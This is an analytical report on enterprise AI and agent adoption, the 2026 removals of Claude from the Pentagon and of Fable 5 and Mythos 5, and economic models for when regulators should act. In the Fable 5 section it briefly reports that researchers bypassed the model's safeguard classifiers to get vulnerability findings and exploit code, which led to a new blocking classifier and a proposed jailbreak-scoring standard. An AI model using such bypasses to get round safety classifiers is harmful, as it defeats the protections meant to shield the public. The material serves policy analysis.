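The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the results. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. An executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"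 in its question from 19 October. The overall share was 25.0% on 1 November, so the new wording has had no obvious effect yet.

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023.

Higher adoption figures usually measure something else. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that this figure covers businesses whose transactions appear in data from the company Ramp, and that a single payment in the month counts as adoption.

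All of these surveys count any use of AI, including an employee asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter. Figures for agents are scarcer and less reliable. Only 7% of the AI users in DSIT's survey had agents, or about 1% of all businesses, but that was in early 2025. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The outsourcing company Genpact found a much higher share in its own survey, with 79% of respondents having agents in production, though only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

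Use is still shallow in most firms that have adopted AI. Only 10% of the British adopters said they used it extensively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found, from a Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026, that 57% of the American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was an hour and a half a week.

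Programming is a clear exception. Anthropic reports that people who use its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. These are a vendor's figures about people who chose its product, but 20 hours is half a working week, and a team that works this way would struggle to meet its deadlines without the agent.

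### Trial use and dependence

A firm depends on an agent if removing it tomorrow would leave important work undone or done much worse. A firm can use an agent every day without depending on it in this way. Many agents never become that important to a firm. Lorica cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that 88% of its AI trials had never reached widespread deployment.

Staffing is probably the best available proxy for dependence, because a firm that still employs the people who used to do the work can usually take it back. By that measure, few firms depend on AI yet. Bonney and colleagues found AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms. Among British businesses that use AI to improve their operations, 6% reported a smaller workforce and 63% no change. The proxy misses some dependent firms, such as one that doubles its workload without hiring (as in the hedging circle) or one that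 moves its clerks to other jobs.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in changing their operations around it. After controlling for these two factors, the number of tasks in which individual workers used AI was not significantly associated with job cuts. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the second premise if entrenchment comes from reorganising work around AI rather than from use alone. Restricting chatbots used by a thousand employees may be easier than restricting one agent that has replaced a department's procedures.

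Firms can also become less willing to let agents act without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two *VentureBeat* surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems after only automated checks or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% did. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered, and some firms may only have cancelled plans, which is easy to do. Still, the drop is evidence against the idea that permissions only ever grow.

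### Several models, cheaper migration and slow diffusion

Messer's *Fortune* commentary includes a chart in which the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rises from 68% to 81%. The same two numbers appear in a16z's survey of 100 technology leaders at very large companies, which counted models "in testing or production". A company with one model in real use and two on trial would qualify, so the figures don't show that most companies could cope with losing a supplier. The 81% was also probably about ten months old when *Fortune* published it, because EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives December 2025 as the end point for other figures from that survey.

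More importantly, a company that uses three models may not have a spare for any of them. In the 2025 edition of its survey, a16z found that companies bought from several suppliers mainly because different models were better at different tasks, and only partly to avoid lock-in. A company that uses one model for programming and another for customer support depends on both suppliers. It does already have a contract and a security approval with each, which would shorten the three weeks in the payments example. But having several suppliers only makes it easier to replace a vendor. It doesn't help a company if a regulator bars agents from releasing payments, because the ban applies whichever model the agents use.

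AI may also make it cheaper to change supplier. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that migrations used to be so painful that vendors could get lazy, and that AI now does the tedious part. This is plausible for rewriting code and moving data, which were most of what kept Oracle's customers from leaving. But it can replace dependence on a software vendor with dependence on coding agents in general. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Those organisations may need coding agents to maintain what they have built.

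In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument against agents as a category quickly becoming hard to remove. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations and institutions change slowly, however fast the models improve. They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. If they are right, people will have years to discover problems with agents before much depends on them.

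The figures for 2026 partly support them. The share of British businesses using AI nearly tripled in under three years, but the average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. But averages can mislead because adoption is uneven. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services were already using AI. A regulator could find it too disruptive to restrict agents at a few big banks, even if the typical business would hardly notice the restrictions.

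Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of slow diffusion is electricity in factories. Electric motors brought little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned whole factories around them. The delay gave people plenty of time to learn about the dangers, but an owner who had rebuilt a factory for electric motors could not easily go back to steam. If agents follow the same course, they will stay easy to remove for years and then become hard to remove within a much shorter period, as firms reorganise. The number of firms using agents would be a poor warning of this change, so it would be more useful to count the firms that have rebuilt their operations around them. In Genpact's survey, 9% of respondents said they had finished this rebuilding.

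## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

Two withdrawals in 2026 give some evidence on the third premise, that entrenchment makes restriction costly and slow. In March the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and they took about seven. In June a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching them. The shutdown took one evening, and both models were back within three weeks.

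### Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The company announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks. Staff used it to turn large amounts of raw data into readable intelligence. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

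*Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over terms of use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for wording that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out.

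A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. Most of the work lay in replacing what people had built around Claude. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software around another model. Developers expected to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data, and some staff had already gone back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

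Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

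Kahn also described a problem that would not appear in any schedule. People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and they check those places. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different mistakes. The staff who had built the most customised workflows are the most exposed to this problem, and they also have the most to rebuild.

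### Staff who expected the order to be reversed

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

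The courts did little to settle the matter. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using the product (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

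Entrenchment can explain the delay with Maven, but it doesn't explain why an official who could have moved sooner chose to wait. People who think a restriction may not last have reason to put off the expensive parts of complying. Many staff also disliked the order. One official told Reuters that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and called the change wasteful. Staff might have resisted less if the order had followed a proven safety fault, so the Pentagon's experience could overstate how long a removal for that reason would take.

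### How long the removal took

Three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

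On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) summarises the report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing the products by the end of August but missed that date because several systems contained Claude. 정 puts the delay at about two months, although the dates suggest closer to five weeks. 정 also dates the designation to February, in which case the removal would have taken slightly longer than the seven months counted from 3 March.

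A few days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

These accounts appear to conflict. In the BBC's account, as 정 reports it, the deadline was missed because Claude was in several systems, and Maven was one of the places where the military used it. Michael said Maven had moved off Claude long before. Both could be right if other systems caused the delay. If Michael is right, Palantir probably rebuilt the most prominent system in about four months, since "months ago" in September can hardly mean later than early July.

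That is much faster than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. Saunders was talking about replacing an existing system with a new one, and a new model inside an already approved system may need less review. The Pentagon may also have hurried the approvals. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, so at least one supplier was ready to start. Less encouragingly, staff may have dropped some of the work or gone back to doing it by hand. An official counting what remains to be moved could reasonably leave out a task that someone now does in Excel, because it no longer uses Claude.

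It is also unclear what Michael's 90% refers to. If it is a share of systems, the remaining 10% could still account for much of the difficult work.

All of these sources have an interest in the answer. The people who warned Reuters about the cost mostly preferred Claude and wanted to keep it. Michael, who told reporters that the transition had "been great", had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Sankar's company had to do the rebuilding, and he says the ability to choose and switch models is driving its commercial growth. His claim of "no operational impact" is also compatible with the lost productivity that staff described to Reuters, because a military operation can go ahead on time even if analysts spend many extra hours preparing for it.

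One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produces as much as four hours on government systems. This mostly describes a benefit that staff never had, rather than that lost productivity, because the comparison is with GenAI.mil, and talks about putting Claude there had failed. The official blamed missing connections, saying that GenAI.mil could not reach an email inbox and that the official could not build agents on it. Other staff may have been able to build agents, since the article's photograph shows a Pentagon team in July teaching sailors to do so.

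The Pentagon's experience supports the word "slow" in the third premise better than the word "costly". Seven months is a long time to remove a product when the military had signed the contract for it less than eight months before the order to remove it. There were costs, but none of these accounts gives a total in money or hours. The one detailed forecast was probably too pessimistic, or at least addressed a different question. If users tell a regulator that an AI system would take 18 months to replace, the regulator should ask which part of the work takes that long and whether faster approvals would shorten it.

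### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and passed risky ones, such as those about cyberattacks or dangerous biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Anthropic's launch announcement said that both could work on their own for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe had tested Fable 5 on a 50-million-line program and reported that in one day it made a change that would have taken a team more than two months.

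The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. IsDown, a service that tracks outages, recorded a notice of the suspension on Claude's status page about three and a half hours after the order came (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud business also withdrew the models from all its users in every region.

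Customers therefore had no useful notice. Anthropic may have had a little more, since Politico reported that the administration had asked the company to take Fable off the market voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

American users could lawfully have kept both models under the order, but it took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. In the payments example, the manufacturer could remove the agent's permission to change bank details because that permission was separate from the others. Anthropic had no similar way to separate American users from foreign ones, and it could not build one in an evening.

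### The disruption on record

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people who had switched to Fable 5 that week could go back to what they had used the week before without changing supplier or account. Fable 5 had also been routing some requests to Opus 4.8 since its launch, so for many users the obvious substitute was already part of the product.

Some services did break. Netlify, which hosts websites and gives their developers access to AI models, reported on the morning of 13 June that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a record of the incident, shows that Netlify closed the incident two days later. The model stayed off for another two weeks, so Netlify must have closed the incident for some other reason, such as a switch to a different model or an end to the failing requests.

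Cosmic, a company whose customers use agents to help run their websites, moved those agents to Opus 4.8 automatically. After Fable 5 came back, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* recommends the older model for most work. Cosmic was advertising its own reliability, so it had an incentive to describe the change as smooth, but it probably wouldn't have made that recommendation if its customers had badly needed Fable 5.

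Two companies' notices are weak evidence about customers in general. The withdrawal probably most disrupted people who had started long tasks, because Fable 5's advantage over Anthropic's other models grew with the length of the task. A firm halfway through a job like Stripe's would have had to finish it with a weaker model or wait, without knowing for how long. Firms seldom publish such problems, but the losses were probably delays to particular projects, since nobody could have reorganised a department around Fable 5 in three days.

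The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence had a different problem, because attacks could continue while the software was unavailable. They could presumably return to the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. On 26 June the government approved access for some of them, a group that Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

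### The reason for the order and the price of return

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) relays a slightly different account from Axios, in which an official said another company claimed to have bypassed the protections on Mythos.

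Anthropic argues that the finding was minor. It says that when it repeated the test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took very little capability away from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but a rival or a government laboratory could check its claim.

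The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders can't weigh the danger it hoped to prevent against the disruption the order caused. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this for chip exports to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

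Access came back with a new restriction. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some disruption to programmers therefore continued after the withdrawal ended, though the interruptions were small. A much narrower response would probably have been possible if this classifier had existed on 12 June. Anthropic and the government reached a remedy they both accepted a little over two weeks after the order.

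The order also does not appear to have followed a trigger set in advance. Anthropic complained afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared score would at least have shown whether the government disagreed with Anthropic about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

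### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | Nearly eight months from the contract, longer from first approval | Three days |
| Time allowed | Six months | None |
| Time taken to remove | About seven months | One evening |
| Replacement | Models from several other suppliers | For many users, an older model from the same supplier |
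| What users had to change | Software, security approvals, agents and working habits | Often only the choice of model |
| Outcome | Use ended | Access returned after 19 days |

Two cases are too few to show how much entrenchment slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude. The removal may have been slower because staff had used Claude for longer, which would fit Collingridge's argument, but the two cases also differ in almost every other way. The Pentagon is slow to change any software, as Kahn's remark about Microsoft Office suggests, and a small company with the same integrations might have finished in weeks. Fable 5 also had an unusually close substitute.

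Fable 5 was widely available, but people did not depend on it. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet removing it caused little documented trouble. A regulator who estimated the order's disruption from the number of people with access would have greatly overestimated it.

The six-month phase-out made it easier for the Pentagon to remove Claude, but only because Claude kept running in the meantime. Sources told Reuters that the military was still using it in the conflict with Iran after the blacklisting. This was tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, but if the Pentagon had discovered that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports, a phase-out would have meant months of corrupted reports. Anthropic removed Fable 5 at once, but people had barely begun to use it. Neither case involved removing a deeply integrated system overnight, which a serious fault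 in a widely used agent might require. Doing that could be far more disruptive than either of these withdrawals.

The Pentagon's experience may also be of limited use for understanding agents. Kahn described Claude on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and was not connected to anything that could, for example, fire a weapon. Reuters' sources, however, described automated workflows and agents that developers had built themselves. These descriptions could both be accurate if most staff asked Claude questions while a smaller group of developers automated their work with it. The developers' experience is the better guide to what removing agents would involve, and they were the ones who complained of losing what they had built. But nobody has published whether they rebuilt it or how long that took.

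Neither withdrawal was a response to evidence from the system's use. The Pentagon objected to limits on what it could do with Claude, and no one had reported that the model was causing harm there. The order against Fable 5 followed a safety finding made after release, but the finding came from researchers who were testing the model. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. The seven months and the single evening therefore measure only the time from a decision to its effect. Calculating how early a trigger must fire also means including the time it takes to find the harm and its cause.

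The Pentagon also replaced AI with other AI, so its experience is evidence about how hard it is to change vendors, but provides little evidence about how hard it is to stop using AI. Michael said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and that the Pentagon's main aim was now to have several. That should make the next change of supplier easier.

Dependence on AI in general may even have grown during the removal. At the conference where Michael gave his 90% figure, another official told Vincent about a new rule for the official's own team. Nobody may enter the office with work they haven't run through AI at least once. The rule doesn't specify a supplier, so if the team follows it for a year or two, it will probably be able to change models easily, but it will have had much less practice working without one.

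## How early a trigger must fire

A trigger has to fire early enough for the response to take effect before the agent becomes too hard to remove. After it fires, people still have to confirm the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Carrying out the decision took about seven months at the Pentagon. Organisations keep adopting the agent in the meantime, so the trigger must fire earlier if the response takes longer or adoption is growing faster.

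### A timing rule

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a million organisations could each use one payments agent. Adoption, a, is the share that have built one into their work, which is smaller than the share that have tried one. Suppose also that restricting these agents becomes too disruptive once adoption passes 40%.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as non-users run out. The simplest such curve is the logistic. On it, the odds of adoption, a/(1 − a), double every T months. If the response lag is L months, the odds double L/T times between the trigger and the response taking effect. To act before adoption passes the limit, the trigger must fire no later than this:

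odds at the trigger = odds at the limit × 2^(−L/T)

At the 40% limit, the odds of adoption are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If the odds double every four months and the response takes 12 months (three to confirm the problem, two to decide and seven to unwind the integrations), the odds double three times during the response. The trigger must therefore fire when the odds are one eighth of 2/3, or 1/12, which is about 7.7% adoption. Adoption then reaches 14% after four months, 25% after eight and 40% after twelve.

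| Response | Lag that counts | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm in 3 months, decide in 2, unwind in 7 | 12 months | 7.7% |
| The same, but unwind in 1 month | 6 months | 19% |
| Stop new integrations at the decision | 5 months | 22% |

In the last row, unwinding still takes seven months, and the existing agents can keep causing harm. But adoption stops growing once regulators decide to act, so only the first five months count towards the limit.

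Only the ratio of L to T matters, so a regulator who can't respond any faster could get the same benefit by slowing adoption. If the odds doubled every eight months instead of every four, the trigger could wait until 19%, just as it could if the regulator halved the lag.

Real doubling times vary widely. The odds that an American firm uses any AI double about every 17 months by the Census Bureau's figures, and the odds that a large organisation is scaling agents double about every 14 months by McKinsey's. At those rates, with a 12-month lag, the trigger could fire as late as 27% to 29% adoption, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow diffusion gives people time. But a particular kind of agent can spread much faster than AI in general. Stein's count of published servers that let agents make payments doubled about every two and a half months. If use grew that fast, the trigger would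 have to fire below 3% adoption.

A regulator who overestimates the doubling time will set the trigger too late. One who assumes four months will set it at 7.7%, but if the true figure is three months, adoption will be 57% when the response takes effect. Unwinding also probably takes longer as organisations depend more on their agents, so the lag is unlikely to stay fixed. Both are reasons to set the trigger somewhat earlier than the formula gives.

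### Whether use can supply the evidence in time

A trigger based on observed harm also requires enough use for the harm to appear. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss once per 100,000 agent-months, where an agent-month is one agent in use for one month. If the losses are independent, the chance of seeing none in n agent-months is e^(−n/100,000). A 95% chance of seeing at least one therefore requires about 300,000 agent-months. If adoption is held at 7.7% of a million potential deployments, about 77,000 agents are running, and reaching that total takes about four months.

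Nobody would normally hold adoption at 7.7%. On the logistic curve in the example, the agents have accumulated about 460,000 agent-months of use by the time adoption reaches that level. The loss would therefore probably appear earlier, at around 5% adoption, and a trigger set to fire at the first case could work.

It would not work for a loss that happens once per million agent-months. The chance of seeing one before adoption reaches 7.7% is 37%. A 95% chance of seeing one requires three million agent-months of use, and adoption passes 40% before agents accumulate that much. If the 12-month response started then, it would take effect at about 85% adoption.

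Even a fairly common loss can be too rare to catch early if identifying its cause takes more than one case. In the payments example, the vendor recognised the fraud only after comparing a dozen cases. At one loss per 100,000 agent-months, it takes about 1.8 million agent-months to have a 95% chance of seeing a dozen cases, and the agents reach that total at 27% adoption. Poor reporting has a similar effect, because if only one victim in ten connects the loss with the agent, known cases are ten times rarer than actual losses.

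If agents can't accumulate enough use to confirm a harm before the last point at which a trigger could safely fire, a trigger that relies on use alone will fire too late. A regulator would instead have to base the trigger on test results or on exposure, such as the number of agents allowed to release payments, and act with less certainty.

With ten million potential deployments instead of one million, 7.7% adoption would involve ten times as much use, and the once-per-million loss would probably appear in time to act. The dilemma is therefore more serious for specialised agents, such as those that only a few hundred banks could use. Extra users add little evidence about failures that a shared fault causes in every agent at once.

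### How sure to be before acting

Triggers that fire on weak evidence will sometimes be false alarms. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, and F the cost of a needless restriction. If the harm is real, early action has a total cost of C_early, including the harm that still occurs, and late action has a total cost of C_late. Waiting costs nothing if the harm is not real. Early action is then cheaper on average when

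(1 − p) × F + p × C_early < p × C_late

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + C_late − C_early)

Suppose a needless restriction causes a loss of 10, early action against a real harm a loss of 20, and late action a loss of 110. The threshold probability of harm above which acting early has the lower expected loss is 10/(10 + 110 − 20), or 10%. At that probability, nine alarms in ten are false. Acting early on all ten causes a loss of 90 from the false alarms and 20 from the real one, for a total of 110. Acting late against the one real harm causes the same loss.

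A regulator could find this hard to defend in public. After nine false alarms, companies may ignore the tenth alarm. The formula leaves out that loss of credibility unless F includes it.

The threshold also depends heavily on the response. If the restriction is a complete ban that costs 60 when needless, the threshold rises to 40%. If instead organisations can remove their agents easily enough to reduce C_late from 110 to 40, the threshold rises to 33%, and waiting for better evidence is much more reasonable.

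F is easy to underestimate because the mere prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. The economist Joshua Gans reports in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Firms that adopt agents can also easily underestimate C_late. If the manufacturer bore the whole cost of a needless restriction but only a quarter of the extra cost of acting late, its own threshold would be 31%, not 10%.

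### The value of keeping a choice open

The false-alarm rule compares acting now with acting late, but people may learn something in between. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how this affects irreversible decisions. According to the summary of the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), a decision-maker should delay an irreversible investment if its benefits are uncertain and there is a chance to learn about them, even at some cost. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

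For example, suppose a firm could disband its payments team and rely entirely on an agent, but could not rebuild the team afterwards. Disbanding the team would gain the firm 10 in the first year. In the second year, the firm would gain 30 if the agent is sound and lose 40 if it is faulty, with equal chances. Disbanding the team now is therefore worth 10 + 15 − 20 = 5 on average, which is better than the 0 from never doing it. But if the firm can find out during the first year whether the agent is sound, from other firms' experience or from tests, it can wait and disband the team only if the agent is sound. Waiting gives it an even chance of gaining 30, which is worth 15 on average.

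The argument depends on the firm learning while it waits. If the firm can find out whether the agent is faulty only by using it, the firm learns nothing by waiting, and disbanding the team looks better again. A third choice is to use the agent for a year and keep the team. Before subtracting the cost of the team, this is worth 10 + 15 = 25, since the firm gets the first year's gain and can stop if the agent is faulty. In this case, the firm should be willing to pay up to 20 to keep its team for that year.

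The irreversible step in the original examples was an action, such as building on wild land, but with agents a regulator can also lose the choice by doing nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied this situation for polluted lakes, which may never recover if pollution control comes too late. They call a period "critical" if failing to act in it means acting later would never be worth the cost, whatever people learn. Information that arrives after a critical period has no economic value, because nobody will act on it.

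Their definition depends on whether a change would ever be worth its cost, not only on whether it is physically possible. A town could convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but doing so might never be worthwhile. Similarly, the manufacturer can always switch off its payments agent, but at some point it may rightly decide to live with a known fault.

Fisher and Hanemann show that option value strengthens the case for control when the current period is critical. If there will still be time to act in the next period, the prospect of learning more can favour either acting now or waiting. In the timing example, the critical point is roughly 7.7% adoption. Before that, a regulator can wait for more evidence and still act in time.

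Economists have also disputed how widely the 1974 result holds. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices or simple linear benefits, whereas firms usually adopt agents gradually. Later work suggested that the result often fails for gradual choices. Narain and colleagues argue that this work treated some sufficient conditions as necessary, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

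### Models of adoption while people learn about harm

Economists who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about whether adoption should be slow. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's danger as time passes, regardless of how many firms use it. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually to speed up adoption once the danger seems small.

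In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. Half of the industries using it would then be unable to stop using it. The ideal path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, because even after 20 years without a disaster, the chance of danger has fallen only to about 8%. Many agent faults take months rather than decades to appear, so the 40-year figure is a poor guide to how slowly firms should adopt agents.

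In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large. When they raise the new technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less and avoiding permanent damage matters more.

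Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves adopt a new technology too quickly, because they ignore damage to others. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries may use the technology freely and high-risk ones have to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach people about risks, but their main model leaves out this learning.

That possibility is central to Gans's model, which has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, so without adoption nobody finds out. The results depend on whether people can reverse adoption when they discover harm. The table applies the model to an illustrative case in which full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also does damage of 4, and the two periods count equally.

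| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible | If use reveals harm but adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Two thirds |
| 30% | None | Full | None |

At a 30% chance of harm, adopting AI is not worthwhile by itself, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit of 1. It becomes worthwhile if people can stop after one period of wide use. If they cannot stop, it is best not to adopt it. Gans also finds that slightly pessimistic planners may adopt an irreversible technology on a limited scale to learn about it.

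This is a good argument against assuming that caution always means delay. But Gans's reversible case has no response lag, because people who discover harm can stop all use at the start of the next period. In the timing example, adoption would keep growing for a year.

The assumption that learning is proportional to adoption also fails for common harms. With a million potential deployments and one loss per 100,000 agent-months, a month at 7.7% adoption has a 54% chance of revealing a loss. A month at 40% adoption has a 98% chance, so about five times as many agents less than double the chance. Wide adoption helps much more when there is only one loss per million agent-months, because the chance rises from 7% to 33%. But evidence of these rarer losses is also the most likely to arrive after the limit. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments to find harms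 while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments suit common harms better than rare ones.

People learn about agents in both ways, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine them in a model where a firm can expand a technology but never reduce it. The firm cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success, and may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can expand by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Under their assumptions, of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

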